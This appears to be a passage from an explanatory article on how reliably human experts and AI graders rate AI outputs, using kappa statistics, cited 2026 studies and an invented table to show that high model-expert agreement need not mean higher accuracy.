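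Averaging ratings also doesn't settle a real difference in priorities. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) had three experts rate AI responses and found that their disagreements followed from different clinical frameworks. When one expert scored a response high, others systematically scored it low. Reliability was lowest on whether the AI kept appropriate boundaries, at 0.087 for one expert and 0.223 for the average of three. Reaching 0.80 would take 42 experts, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Their average would be stable, but it would depend on how many followers of each framework the researchers happened to recruit.

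The same can happen with critiques. In the file-path example, half of a panel might imagine a public website and rate the complaint about error messages 6 out of 7, while the other half imagines a private script and rates it 2. The average would be 4, a score no rater gave. It would be better to tell the raters who will run the program, or to report the two groups separately.

### Human agreement as a yardstick for AI graders

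When researchers check an AI grader against people, inconsistency among the people can explain part of any gap between their scores and the grader's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), it could explain little, because the nine annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967.

When people disagree a lot, a model can agree with them more than they agree with each other. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) evaluated their own company's search tool. Three biomedical experts judged whether each AI answer to a medical question stated, contradicted or didn't address certain required claims. The average kappa was 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between an expert and Claude Sonnet 5, the AI judge.

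Raters agreed only moderately on whether an answer stated a claim (alpha 0.53), even though the task resembles a mention question. One required claim was that the frailest heart patients have a "substantially higher" incidence of stroke. Raters could easily differ over whether an answer that mentions a higher risk, without saying how much higher, states this claim.

Claude's higher kappa could mean that it was more accurate than the experts. Suppose the answers are yes or no, each equally common, and all mistakes are independent. Experts who are right 85% of the time and a model that is right 93% of the time would produce roughly these kappas. But the model can also come out ahead when it is less accurate, as in this invented example with 100 claims:

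| Claims | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 easy ones | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 10 that only A understands | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 that only B understands | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 that only C understands | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| **Total right** | 80 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Any two experts disagree on 20 of the 100 claims, but the model disagrees with each expert on only 10. If everyone says yes to half the claims, kappa is 0.60 between experts and 0.80 between an expert and the model. The model agrees more with each expert because it always gives the obvious answer, which each expert sometimes correctly rejects. Agreement alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the model is more accurate than the experts. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the disputed claims and establish the right answers.

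Dorm and Vesterbacka interpret their result cautiously, as alignment with a noisy panel rather than superiority to it. Before the experts started, the researchers set minimum levels of agreement among them, 0.80 for whether a claim was stated and 0.667 for the three-way label. The experts fell short of both, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the AI judge was good enough.

Another common comparison favours the model. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) trained two people on 30 examples of surgeons' feedback to trainees and tested them on 30 others. It compared their scores with each other, but compared the model's scores with their average, which is less noisy than either person's scores. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.48, an equally good third expert's scores would correlate at about 0.56 with their average. The Alternative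 Annotator Test, which Pereira and colleagues used, is fairer because it compares the model and each person with the same raters.

Even with this advantage, models can agree with experts less than the experts agree with each other. In Peng, Cheng and colleagues' *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three experts reviewed 60 reports in which AI agents analysed industrial data. They judged whether each report drew conclusions that a failed check on the data had ruled out. Kappa among the experts was 0.72, while three AI readers had kappas of 0.26, 0.53 and 0.60 with the experts' majority. On the 40 reports where a check had failed, the experts found this problem in 45%, and the AI readers found it in 30%, 52% and 72%.

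Agreement among AI graders is a poor substitute for a comparison with people. Peng and colleagues' three AI readers all gave the same verdict on 34 of the 60 reports, but about one in eight of those verdicts differed from the experts' majority. Agreement between repeated runs of one model is an even poorer substitute, because the runs share the same biases. When Granqvist and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times on the same answers, kappa between the runs was 0.92, compared with 0.69 for people who rated an answer twice. Averaging such runs is like averaging one person's repeated ratings rather than those of a panel.
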